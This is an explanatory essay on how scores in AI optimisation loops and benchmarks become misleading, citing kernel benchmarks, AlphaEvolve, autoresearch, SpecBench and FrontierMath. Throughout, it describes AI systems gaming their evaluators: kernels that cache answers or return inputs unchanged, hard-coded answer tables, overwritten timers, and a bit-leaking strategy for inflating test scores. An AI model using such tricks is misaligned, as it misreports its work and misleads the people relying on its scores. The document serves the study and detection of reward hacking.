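# Scoring anomalies and evaluation-boundary problems in AI-driven optimisation: how to tell when a metric has become misleading

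## How an AI optimisation loop uses a score

An AI optimisation loop repeatedly proposes candidate solutions to a problem, scores each one automatically and builds on the best. The candidates may be programs, trained models or mathematical constructions. Researchers use such loops to speed up software, improve the training of language models and look for mathematical objects that nobody has found by hand. A loop can run unattended for hundreds of rounds, selecting candidates by score instead of by human review. Anyone who reads the results therefore needs to know when a score has become misleading and how much this has affected the results.

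*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) describes a typical case. Language models were asked to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor and do the arithmetic in neural networks. One kernel was meant to compute softmax, which rescales each row of a table of numbers so that the row adds up to one. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark for such programs, accepted the kernel's output as correct and scored it at 283 times the baseline speed, although the kernel had written only 0.3% of its output. Agarwal and colleagues investigated only because a 283-fold speedup is physically impossible for an operation that spends its time moving data through memory.

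KernelBench's check accepts an output that differs from the right answer by less than a fixed tolerance, which is 0.01 at the numerical precision of these tests. Each row of this softmax problem holds 393,216 numbers, so a correct entry is about 0.0000025, and an output of all zeros passes. Zeros pass on 4 of the 60 problems that Agarwal and colleagues examined. It may be that only these four problems are badly scaled, and that the scores on the other 56 can be trusted once the four are repaired or dropped. The four may instead be a symptom of a wider problem with the evaluator, the code that checks a candidate and gives it a score. The evaluator checks whether the outputs are close to the expected values on a few test inputs, not whether the kernel did the computation, so other kernels may pass without doing it on problems where nobody has noticed.

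A scoring anomaly is an error confined to identifiable items, runs or settings, and fixing it makes the score mean what it was intended to mean. An evaluation-boundary problem is a gap between the score and the property users want to improve, caused by what the evaluator does not check, cover or protect. Neither term is standard. Researchers mostly call such cases benchmark bugs, measurement errors, specification gaming or reward hacking, and those labels do not correspond exactly to the two categories used here.

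An unusually large speed-up is a reason to investigate, but its size alone doesn't show that it is wrong. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes using a team of coding agents to optimise three kernels from large language models. In early runs on one kernel, the speed-up sometimes passed 1000× because the benchmark reused the same input tensors on every repetition, so the agent's kernel could store its first answer and return it each time. On a different kernel, which picks out the 2,048 highest-scoring positions in a text, the paper reports 1101× as a real gain, measured on the team's own machine. This is plausible because when a text has 2,048 positions or fewer, the kernel selects them all and skips the scoring, while the reference code in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, still scores and ranks them. The reference code is also slow, and an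 existing library kernel already achieved a 52× speed-up over it.

### One round of the loop

Each round has five steps: proposal, execution, scoring, comparison and promotion. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, applies these steps to a population of programs. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on 67 mathematical problems and explains the approach with the small puzzle of finding a graph on 50 vertices that has as many edges as possible but no triangles or cycles of length four.

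A language model receives some of the better programs found so far, along with any advice from the user, and writes modified versions. The harness, the software that runs candidates, executes them and passes their output to the evaluator. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used for most searches, each candidate is a search procedure rather than a graph written out directly. It has a fixed time budget of, say, 100 seconds to improve on the best construction so far. The evaluator, which the user normally supplies, then examines the best object the program found and returns a score. In the graph puzzle, the score would be the number of edges minus a penalty for any forbidden cycle. The loop then compares the programs' scores and makes the higher-scoring programs the parents of the next generation.

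AlphaEvolve optimises whatever number the user's evaluator returns, so a small change in the evaluator changes the kind of solution it produces. In search mode, the evaluator scores each program on the best single object it finds, and Georgiev and colleagues accept that the evolved search code may be hard to interpret. When they wanted a construction that works at every problem size, they scored each program on its results across a range of sizes. They also saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes in some verifiers.

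The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a much simpler version, *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), which uses three files. A person writes the instructions in the first. The second holds the data preparation and evaluation code, which nobody changes during a run. The agent edits only the third, which contains the model and its training procedure. In each experiment, the agent makes a change, trains a small language model for five minutes and reads the score. It keeps the change if the score improved and discards it if not. This allows about twelve experiments an hour and a hundred in a night. The loop compares each new version with a single current best version instead of maintaining a population.

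The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text held back from training, and lower is better. The loop optimises this score after five minutes of training on one particular machine, which is a narrower goal than a good language model. Karpathy acknowledges this and notes that results from different machines are not comparable. The restriction can affect what the agent finds. An O'Reilly article describes one user's overnight run, in which the agent kept nine of 40 experiments. Its biggest single gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of data the model processes before each adjustment, because smaller batches allow more adjustments in five minutes. The score does not measure whether the same change would help a week-long training run.

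Designers of these loops usually prevent the agent from altering the evaluator. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a loop in which an external program measures every trial and sends the score, the timing and any failure report to the next agent, so an agent cannot raise its score by editing its code to print a better number. Luo and colleagues similarly let their agents change only the kernel, but the caching trick still worked because a kernel could recognise inputs it had already seen without access to the benchmark's files.

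Unlike an ordinary benchmark, an optimisation loop promotes high-scoring candidates, using them as starting points for later proposals. A wrong score in a published table misinforms readers, but in a loop it can get a candidate promoted, and that candidate's descendants can inherit whatever earned the undeserved points. Repeatedly keeping whatever scores highest creates selection pressure, which favours lucky errors as well as real improvements.

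### Target, rule, score and claim

A phrase such as "374 times faster" involves four things: the property somebody wants, the evaluator's rule, the score of one run, and the claim a person makes from that score. The figure is for a kernel generated by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and identified in *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The kernel's task was to compute ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged.

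The target is the property users want improved. Here, users want a program that computes ReLU correctly on any numbers a neural network supplies and runs faster than existing code.

In Zhang and colleagues' protocol, the evaluation harness compiles the kernel, then runs it and the PyTorch reference on the same test inputs. The standard benchmark draws these inputs at random from between 0 and 1. The two outputs must agree within a tolerance of 0.001. After three warm-up runs, the harness times ten more and averages them. The speed-up is the reference's time divided by the kernel's time.

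This run scored 374, which was accurate under the rule. The kernel checked whether its input had the same dimensions as the test input and, if so, returned that input unchanged. This gives the correct ReLU output for numbers between 0 and 1 and takes almost no time.

The claim that GPT-5.5 has made ReLU 374 times faster would be false, because real networks routinely produce negative numbers. The timer and the comparison both worked correctly, but the scoring rule covered only part of the target, so the score doesn't support a claim about all of it.

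A claim can also be wrong because of the baseline it uses. Under the standard protocol, GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.43 times the speed of PyTorch, counting the fastest correct kernel from five attempts at each problem. When Zhang and colleagues tested each kernel on more varied inputs and switched on TF32, the average fell to 0.88, slower than PyTorch. TF32 is a mode that lets recent Nvidia chips multiply matrices much faster with little loss of accuracy. A programmer can turn it on with a single line of code, but the standard baseline leaves it off. Of the 250 problems, the faster baseline alone affected 21.2%, the stricter tests alone 11.6%, and both together 2.4%. A kernel in the 21.2% could be correct and accurately timed, but calling it "faster than PyTorch" would still be wrong for anyone who uses PyTorch with TF32 on, because the standard baseline timed PyTorch with it off. The lower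 average doesn't settle how capable the models are, since GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on the middle tier of problems at a lower numerical precision, where PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default.

A claim can also reach well past the thing that the evaluator timed. Agarwal and colleagues asked how much faster a whole model would run with the new kernels. The saving, as a share of the original running time, is

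saving = Σ sᵢ (1 − 1/σᵢ),

where sᵢ is the share of running time that operation i takes up and σᵢ is the speed-up of its kernel. Their verified kernels had a median speed-up of 1.235×. Applied to an operation that takes 3% of the time, this saves about 0.6%. In a language model with 70 billion parameters, the operations that such kernels could plausibly improve took 8.9% of the running time, and the realistic projected gain was 1.32%. In a recommendation model they took 58.2%, and the projection was 8.63%. The benchmark supplies σ. Somebody who wants to say "the model will run faster" has to go and measure s.

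A score can also be wrong because a sound scoring rule was carried out incorrectly. At one point Agarwal and colleagues mistakenly gave the reference and the candidate different random weights, which made three correct convolution kernels appear to be off by 140%.

### Validity, Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and reward hacking

In educational and psychological testing, validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation of a score. It is a property of the interpretation rather than the test. For example, KernelBench's score for the ReLU kernel is strong evidence that the kernel is fast on inputs between 0 and 1, but it provides no evidence about negative inputs.

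A score can become less valid with use. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Her "target" is the score people pursue.) The American psychologist Donald Campbell had made a similar point earlier, in formulations that go back to 1969. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more prone it becomes to corruption and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. His example was the achievement test, which is a fair indicator under ordinary teaching but a poor one once teachers teach to it. Similar distortion occurs in optimisation loops,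 where a bad score misdirects the search as well as misrepresenting its progress.

Reward hacking, the version of the problem that AI researchers discuss most, means raising a score by satisfying its literal rule without achieving the target. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* defines it similarly for code-optimising loops, as an easily computed proxy improving while the true objective, under more realistic evaluation, stays the same or gets worse. There are several examples from kernel optimisation. Import AI (2025) covered a Sakana AI system with claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100×, some of them bogus because the system had found a way around the correctness check. The checks in *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a kernel benchmark, flagged 589 submissions from AI agents, 14.5% of the total. The most common trick was to compute at lower precision than the task required, and another was to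 overwrite the timing function.

None of these ideas alone is enough to tell whether an odd score is a local error or a sign of a deeper gap. Validity is a judgement about how a score is interpreted, and either a scoring anomaly or an evaluation-boundary problem can make it low. Goodhart's law and Campbell's law describe what tends to happen to a measure under pressure, so they are a poor guide to any single score. The 283× softmax kernel, for example, arose without optimisation pressure. A model wrote it, no loop had selected earlier versions, and the check was flawed from the start. In the overnight run that the O'Reilly article describes, progress stalled because a code-formatting tool kept changing a learning-rate setting from 0.5 to 0.3 after the agent saved its file. Nobody had gamed the scores, which were plausible but came from a different program from the one the agent had written.

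The label "reward hacking" describes an individual case more closely but still leaves the question open. *KernelBench v0.1*, from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a pattern in which a kernel does nothing and the evaluator reads its output from reused memory. Clearing the memory between runs would block that trick without changing the rest of the benchmark. The ReLU kernel is also reward hacking, but fixing that problem requires someone to decide which inputs matter to users, and the decision affects every other kernel that passed on inputs between 0 and 1.

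Labelling a run as reward hacking also doesn't establish how much of its score is real. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) tested Karpathy's loop on a practical task, identifying verses of the Quran in noisy speech transcripts, with an error score on which an empty program gets 2.0. Three runs of OpenAI's Codex averaged 0.007, against 0.078 for three runs of Anthropic's Claude Code. The Codex programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse identifiers, largely memorised answers to individual test rows, while Claude Code's contained none. Codex's runs were plainly reward hacking, but all six programs were built on the same general matching algorithm, which worked. To separate real performance from reward hacking, an investigator has to find out which scores the fault affects and whether the remaining ones are still meaningful after a repair.

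## What makes a score evidence, and how repeated selection weakens it

A high score is evidence of a real improvement to the extent that real improvements earn high scores more often than other candidates do. A likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

LR = P(high score | real improvement) / P(high score | no improvement)

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a candidate scores high if it is a real improvement, divided by the probability that it scores high if it isn't. When the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1, and a high score is no evidence of whether the candidate is a real improvement.

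The strength of a pass as evidence depends heavily on the ratio's denominator, which is the rate at which candidates that aren't real improvements pass. Suppose 10% of a loop's candidates are real improvements, 80% of those pass the evaluator's test, and 2% of the others also pass, through luck or a small error. The ratio of the two pass rates is 40. Out of 1,000 candidates, 80 real improvements and 18 others would pass, so a user who sees a candidate pass can be about 82% confident (80 out of 98) that it is a real improvement.

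Now suppose the language model writing the candidates finds an exploit, and 40% of the candidates that improve nothing start to pass. The 80 real improvements still pass, but so do 360 others. The ratio drops to 2, and the user's confidence should drop to about 18% (80 out of 440). That is still above the initial 10%, so whether the test is worth keeping depends on how much harm a wrong promotion would do.

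The evaluator in this example is unchanged, and it scores good candidates exactly as before. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) runs a known good solution through a test for each of its 30 programming tasks, but this kind of check gives information only about the numerator. The denominator depends on which bad candidates the loop produces, and that can change from one round to the next.

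In one SpecBench run, for example, OpenAI's Codex had to write a C compiler under the control of AIDE, a search procedure that extends the highest-scoring version so far. SpecBench shows the coding agent tests that check one feature at a time and holds out tests that check the same features in combination. One early version was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. For another version, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. AIDE selected this version, which only looked up answers and passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the held-out ones.

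### Evidence for a ranking and evidence for a level

A likelihood ratio, like validity, is always specific to a claim. For example, a score can rank candidates well but be a poor estimate of how good any of them is.

Koyejo's Stanford essay *Compass and certificate* builds on this difference. A score that guides development only has to show whether a team's latest change helped. When a score is used to certify a system, the level of the score itself has to be meaningful, because somebody will rely on it to decide whether the system is ready for use. The philosopher Michael Scriven named these uses formative and summative evaluation in 1967.

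Koyejo relies mainly on a 2019 experiment in which Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for well-known image-recognition benchmarks. On ImageNet, the accuracy of existing models fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking barely changed. The old scores had been good evidence of which models were better, but not of how accurate they were.

An optimisation loop mostly uses the ranking, since it only checks whether a new candidate beats the current best. The people who announce the result usually want the score's absolute level. Koyejo describes the typical failure as a migration, in which someone applies a number produced for one use to the other without new evidence. A team that misreads a development score may waste a training cycle, but wrongly certifying an unready system can harm users who had no part in the measurement.

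A badly calibrated score can still mislead a loop, because the ranking can be wrong too. In the C compiler case, the lookup table outranked the genuine compiler. Koyejo cautions that Recht's result covers a fresh, harder draw from the same task, and that reward hacking or training aimed at the benchmark can upset the order. In SpecBench, every model came close to full marks on the visible tests while the held-out results varied widely, so the visible scores were little help even for ranking.

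Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on the evaluation and safety of language models, give the difference between score and competence a simple notation:

ε = |B − C|

B is the benchmark score, C is the competence it is supposed to measure, and ε is the gap between them. If we use the held-out pass rate as a proxy for C, the gap was 10 points for the genuine compiler and 97 for the lookup table.

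If the gap had the same size and direction for every candidate, the ranking would stay intact, which is close to what happened with the image models. A loop runs into trouble when the gap differs between candidates. Because every score B is the sum of C and the error B − C, a loop that keeps the highest B favours both candidates with high competence and candidates with a large error in their favour, and it cannot distinguish between them.

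Estimating the gap requires B and C to be on a common scale. Two pass rates share one, but a kernel's speed-up and a user's satisfaction do not. Where no common scale exists, Ulurmak and Kurban suggest comparing rankings or changes. The measurement of C also has to be independent of B. If both use the same test items or the same model as judge, they can share an error and agree while both are wrong. A noisy measurement of C can also show a gap where none exists, so C needs to be measured more than once.

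Ulurmak and Kurban hypothesise that when people repeatedly select on a benchmark that contains an exploitable error, the score may improve faster than competence does. A study testing this has to fix its design in advance and record the selection process, the score and an outside measure of the target. Gains that reappeared on unseen items, under other test conditions and on outside tasks would count against the hypothesis. Their own audit of ten models doesn't test it, because the audit uses public figures from differing protocols and they estimated 13 of its 70 base values.

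### Selection on noise and selection on a flaw

The error B − C can come from chance in the measurement or from a flaw in the evaluator, and a loop will select on either. Suppose 100 candidates are all equally good and each score contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The top-scoring candidate will on average appear about 2.5 points better than it is. The figure is about 1.5 points with ten candidates and about 3.2 with 1,000. Nobody has cheated and the evaluator is right on average about every candidate, so the bias comes entirely from picking the highest score.

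A fresh measurement of the winner removes this gain. The new noise is independent of the noise that led to its selection, so the winner's expected advantage is zero. Measuring every candidate four times and averaging halves the noise, which reduces the expected false gain to about 1.25 points. But an exploit worth 2.5 points raises the score by that amount on every run, so averaging makes the inflated score more precise without correcting it.

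Whether a measurement counts as fresh depends on where the noise came from. Running a program again on the same test items gives new timings and new random numbers, but a program that happens to suit those items will suit them again. Testing on new items from the same source corrects for this, but not for a flaw in the scoring rule that applies to all items, such as a tolerance so loose that an output of zeros passes.

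Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind encountered both noise and flaws in one project, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes are small classifiers that read the internal activations of Gemini, Google's language model, to detect requests for help with cyber attacks. A probe's quality depends partly on its random seed, which sets the values it starts training from. They trained each type of probe from 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest loss on validation data.

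The chosen seed's loss on separate test data was lower than that of the seed ranked in the middle on validation, by 0.008 on average and a median of 0.003, so some of the gain was real. Unlike the equal candidates in the invented example, probes from different seeds do differ, and selecting on validation captured part of that difference. But the gain was small compared with the effect of the probe's design. With the middle seed for each design, test loss was 0.064 for a simple linear probe and 0.025 for the best design.

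They then had AlphaEvolve search for better designs, starting from an existing type, the attention probe. In a single large run, it wrote and scored about 2,500 variants. The score was a weighted validation error that left out jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and false alarms on very long inputs. Test error fell from 3.53% for the attention probe to 2.87% for a design from early in the run and 2.53% for one from the end. Kramár and colleagues estimate that the run closed about half of the gap between the attention probe and the best possible result.

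The test results were still less impressive than the validation curve. Kramár and colleagues think a large early drop in validation error came from "climbing randomness", because some seeds happen to do better on that particular weighted score. They responded by scoring each candidate on several seeds. Noise may not fully explain the gap, though, because they deliberately made the test data different in kind from the validation data, and that alone could make a probe do worse.

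The results on individual datasets fit that caution. The attention probe missed 87.88% of attacks hidden in very long inputs, while the final AlphaEvolve design missed only 4.76%. But on a set of known jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.40%, the early design 42.28% and the final design 11.28%. False alarms on long inputs also rose, from zero with the probe to 1.72% with the final design. The score included neither the known jailbreaks nor these false alarms, so the search did not select for designs that did well on them. Results left out of the score did not always get worse, though. On a second set of jailbreaks, written by another model, the share missed fell from 43.39% to 27.61%.

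Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to write better jailbreaks, with a scoring rule that counted the absence of a response as a success for the attacker. AlphaEvolve produced extremely long prompts that crashed the servers, which then returned nothing. Repeated measurement would have confirmed the high score, because the problem was a flaw in the rule rather than noise. The team changed the rule so that a missing response counts as a failure.

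### How reuse weakens a test set's guarantee

A loop that keeps scoring candidates on the same test items gradually picks up information about those items. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) works out how much this can inflate a score.

In Gallego's model, the evaluator holds N test instances, randomly sampled from a larger population. A candidate earns a payoff on each instance, and B is the width of the range of possible payoffs, so B is 100 if payoffs run from 0 to 100. (This B is unrelated to the one in |B − C|.) The candidate's measured score is its average payoff on the N instances. Its population score is the average it would get over the whole population.

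Each time the loop compares a new candidate with the current best, the answer is yes or no, which is one bit of information about the test instances. The number of bits that have leaked to the proposer in this way is k. The last symbol, β, is the probability of error that the user is willing to accept. Gallego proves that, with probability at least 1 − β, no candidate in the run has a measured score that exceeds its population score by more than a radius r. The radius is of the order of B√((k + ln(1/β))/N), and the appendix gives it exactly:

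r = B √( [(k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)] / (2N) )

The proof counts the candidates a run could reach. The first candidate cannot depend on the test instances, because the proposer has not yet received any feedback. After one yes-or-no answer there are two possible next candidates, after two answers there are four, and so on. A run that leaks k bits can therefore reach at most 2^(k+1) candidates, including the first. For any single candidate fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its score on a random sample exceeds its true score by more than r. Adding up those chances over all 2^(k+1) candidates gives the formula, in which (k + 1) ln 2 is the logarithm of the number of candidates. The proof requires no assumptions about the proposer's reasoning or goals.

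With β at 5%, the formula gives these values:

| Leaked bits k | Test instances N | Radius r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0.068 B |
| 100 | 400 | 0.302 B |
| 100 | about 7,900 | 0.068 B |
| 10 | 3 | 1.33 B |
| 1,920 | 3 | 14.9 B |

A test set of 400 instances guarantees an unselected candidate's score to within about 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. After 100 comparisons, the guarantee widens to about 30 points, and restoring the original precision would take a test set nearly 20 times as large. Karpathy's *autoresearch* loop makes about 100 comparisons in a night, and its agent sees the actual score, so it receives more than one bit from each comparison.

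The last two rows of the table come from Gallego's own kernel benchmarks, which have three test configurations per task. Even if each of ten rounds leaked only one bit, the radius would be wider than the whole range of possible scores and would therefore guarantee nothing. The harness actually returns three 64-bit throughput figures per round, or 1,920 bits over ten rounds. Certifying a ten-round run to within a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations with one-bit feedback and about 67,000 with the full figures.

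The scores can still be right when the bound guarantees nothing, because the bound covers the worst possible proposer. Most of the gains in Gallego's kernel experiments did carry over to a held-out configuration. The bound shows how little we can conclude from the scores without a separate test.

Gallego also shows that the bound cannot be improved, except by constant factors, under an assumption he calls richness. This assumption requires that candidates can perform better or worse depending on the kind of instance they are running on. Specifically, the instances must divide into m equally likely classes, and for any choice of classes there must be a candidate that scores σ points above a base level on some, σ points below it on others and exactly at the base level on the rest.

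Under that assumption, a proposer can inflate its score by asking simple yes-or-no questions. It pairs the classes, and for each pair it submits a candidate that does well on the first class and badly on the second, and asks whether this beats a neutral candidate. The answer shows which class happens to have more instances in the test set. After m/2 questions, the proposer builds a final candidate that does well on the more common class of every pair and badly on the other. Over the whole population the gains and losses cancel, so this candidate is no better than the neutral one, but on the test set it scores higher by at least (σ/8)√(m/N) on average.

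The theorem requires m to be at most a quarter of N, so with 400 instances it covers up to 100 classes and 50 questions. If σ is at its maximum in the model, half the range, the guaranteed inflation is about 3 points on a scale of 100. Gallego's simulation of the same case gives about 14 points. The upper bound for 50 leaked bits is about 22 points, so a simple strategy can get fairly close to the worst case.

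Programs often satisfy the richness assumption without anyone arranging it. A kernel needs to read the size of its input, so it can also branch on that size. In Gallego's experiments, language models wrote kernels that did this without being prompted to. A second result limits the inflation when a candidate can name only individual values, at most L of them, and no single value has a probability above μ. The expected inflation is then at most 2σL√(μ/N).

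Gallego uses a cryptographic kernel as an example. If the test instances differ in their modulus, which standards bodies fix, a model can list the few values in use and write a branch for each. If they differ in size, drawn from about 100,000 possibilities, listing 128 of them gains almost nothing. But this protection works only against candidates that list single values. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, a strategy that grouped the values into ranges inflated the score about 47 times as much as one that listed them individually.

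These results concern the difference between a measured score and a population score under the same scoring rule, but the rule itself may be wrong. The softmax kernel that left most of its output unwritten would pass KernelBench's check on any input of that size. Its measured and population scores agree, so Gallego's bound holds even though the kernel doesn't compute softmax. A larger test set or fewer comparisons protect against overfitting to particular instances, but they cannot correct a rule that fails to measure the target.

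### What longer searches do in practice

Before today's coding agents existed, researchers had seen that optimising for a score can make it a worse measure of its target. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in reward models, which predict human ratings and provide the scores that developers use to train language models.

The most direct test on optimisation loops is *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper. It uses a public score, which the agent sees and optimises, and a private score, which never enters the loop. For 43 kernel tasks from KernelBench, the public score is the kernel's speed-up in isolation, and the private score is the training speed of a complete model that uses the kernel. For ten problems from ALE-Bench, a set of difficult optimisation tasks such as scheduling, packing and routing, the public score covers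 a limited number of test cases, and the private score covers the full hidden set.

The study ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 on every task three times, for 100 steps each time, in five versions of the loop. It counts a run as reward hacking if the public score improved but the private score did not. By that definition, 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs were reward hacking.

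The gap between public and private success rates also grew with the length of the search. On the kernel tasks, it was 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and 57.8 after 100. (The abstract calls these figures the percentage of reward hacking, but the results section defines them as the gap between the two success rates.) The study's proposed explanation is that early steps find most of the legitimate gains, and later steps increasingly select candidates that exploit the public score.

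These figures are good evidence that a public gain often fails to carry over, and weaker evidence of exploitation. A kernel counts as a public success if it runs at all faster than the reference, and as a private failure if the whole model doesn't train faster. A kernel that exploits nothing can easily meet both conditions. As Agarwal and colleagues calculated, a faster kernel can save less than 1% of a model's running time, and ordinary variation in timing can hide a saving of that size. Noise also inflates the public score in longer runs, because the best of 100 noisy measurements is more likely to beat the reference than the best of ten. On ALE-Bench, the study equates reward hacking with overfitting to the public test cases, which is the kind of inflation Gallego's bound describes.

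How often a model's public gains fail to carry over is also a separate measure from the average gap between its public and private improvement. On the kernel tasks, in the basic version of the loop, GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate of such failures (70.5%) but the largest gap, while Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate (84.0%) but the smallest gap.

The other four versions of the loop asked the model to review its own search for signs of exploitation. On the kernel tasks, the rate was 78.5% without a review, 61.5% when a review followed each step with a probability of 15%, and 59.1% when a review followed every new best score. It didn't fall with probabilities of 10% or 20%, which gives little reason to rely on the 15% result elsewhere. On ALE-Bench, reviewing after each new best score raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%. The reviews didn't change the public score, so the loop kept promoting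 whatever scored highest.

Zhao and colleagues, who also carried out the workshop study, studied longer searches again in SpecBench. Its private tests check only behaviour that the written specification requires, so a correct program should pass both the visible and private suites. The typical gap between visible and private results stayed above zero throughout the search for every agent tested, and the 90th-percentile gap often grew as the search went on. The effect of the search method varied by agent. Codex had its largest gap when the search kept the best version so far, as *autoresearch* does, whereas the open-source agent OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE's tree search.

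More selection doesn't always mean more reward hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a loop that selects among AI agents, each with rewritten software around the model, and keeps those with the best numerical grade. Like the workshop study, it compares a kernel's own speed-up with its effect in a larger workload. Reward hacking became less common in later agents on 38 combinations of kernel and training task that weren't used in the selection. The paper doesn't identify which rewrites caused this. The loop never selected on kernel speed, so the result doesn't show whether reward hacking would also have declined if it had.

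## Scoring anomalies: errors confined to particular items, runs or settings

A wrong score is a scoring anomaly if an investigator can trace the error to particular test items, runs or settings, and if fixing it restores the claim the score was meant to support without changing what the evaluation tests. A wrong entry in an answer key usually qualifies, because someone can correct the entry and regrade the stored answers without changing what the benchmark tests.

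Some errors meet only the second condition. FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems, run by the research institute Epoch AI. When Epoch AI arranged second reviews of a random subsample, the reviewers found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Correcting these errors would not have changed the benchmark's purpose, but nobody knew which problems outside the subsample were wrong. Users could allow for an error rate in the overall score, but they couldn't tell whether a particular model had lost points because of faulty problems.

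Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, is an example of the reverse. Its safeguards stop it from answering some requests itself. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, this cut its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% (second place) to 55.56% (94th place). The cause is clear, but a tester who bypasses the safeguards measures a model that the public can't use. The lower score is a poor measure of how much science the underlying model knows, but it may be a fair measure of what a customer gets, so whether it is an error depends on which of these the score is meant to show.

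The effect was smaller on another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, where the safeguards passed some tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 22.8% on the tasks Fable 5 answered itself, 17.6% on the diverted tasks and 22.0% overall. Fable 5 might not have scored 22.8% on the whole exam, because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest.

### Where the errors come from

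Random variation affects almost every score, because a language model can solve a problem in one run and miss it in the next. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* compares two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on 48 problems from the benchmark's hardest tier. Each run solved six (13%), including two that the other missed, for a combined total of eight. Chance may not explain all of the difference, since one run used OpenAI's web app and the other used Epoch's own software.

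Chance doesn't systematically favour any candidate, but it can give two equally good models quite different scores on a small test. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives an example from the same tier. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to 28 of the 48 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch holds back, but the 30-point difference was not statistically significant. More runs would average out the model's inconsistency, but only more problems would reduce the uncertainty that comes from having so few.

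Wrong answer keys mostly lower scores, because a correct answer won't match an incorrect key. They can also raise a score if the key matches a common mistake, though that is unlikely when the answer is a twelve-digit number. Better candidates lose more points, because a wrong key lowers the score only of a candidate that can solve the problem.

The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two such repairs from January 2026. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch could regrade the answers it already had. GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2 had solved that problem. The other fault was in the problem statement, so the models had been answering the wrong question. Epoch had to rerun the corrected problem for every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at its "high" setting solved it. GPT-5.2 Pro solved both problems, which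 together were worth about four percentage points, while the repairs did not change the score of any model that could solve neither.

Harness faults can move a score in either direction, and they often affect only one candidate. When Epoch tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon after its release, the model's API (the interface through which outside software sends it requests) kept failing. Epoch retried each affected problem at least ten times and then marked it wrong, so such failures can only lower a score. Epoch marked 3 of the 48 problems in Tier 4 and 10 of the 290 in the lower tiers wrong for this reason. xAI's Grok 4 had API errors on 8 of the 48 and scored 2%.

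The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes a fault that raised a model's score on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in published software. IQuest-Coder beat much larger competitors, apparently because someone had misconfigured the test environment and left in the complete version history, including changes made after the bug. The model read the existing fixes instead of writing its own. Deleting the later history corrects the fault without changing the task. Any model tested in that environment could have looked up the fixes, but only those that did so would have gained an advantage.

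A setting, such as the computing time allowed per problem, causes errors when somebody compares two scores without knowing that it differed. The difference can favour either score, although developers have an incentive to choose settings that suit their own models. In December 2024 OpenAI claimed that its o3 model solved more than 25% of FrontierMath. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported the following April that Epoch had measured about 10%. OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of the model, and the set of problems had changed between the two tests. Epoch also lists as possible reasons that OpenAI used a more powerful scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions) and more computing time. Both scores may have been accurate, in which case the mistake would be to treat them as measurements of the same thing.

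Differences that large seem unusual on simpler tests. When Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond itself, most of the scores developers had published closely matched its own results.

### How much the settings matter

Epoch AI's researchers tried to measure the effect of individual settings. *Why benchmarking is hard*, an Epoch newsletter piece that gives its authors' own views, covers their experiments and figures from developers. The range for GLM-4.6 comes from The Decoder's description of Epoch's chart.

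| What changed | Model and benchmark | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature | gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond | Between 74% and 80% |
| Scaffold | GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11 points |
| Scaffold | Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified | Up to 15 points |
| API provider | GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond | From about 80% to below 40% |
| Type of API | MiniMax's model on tau-bench | 23 points, according to MiniMax |

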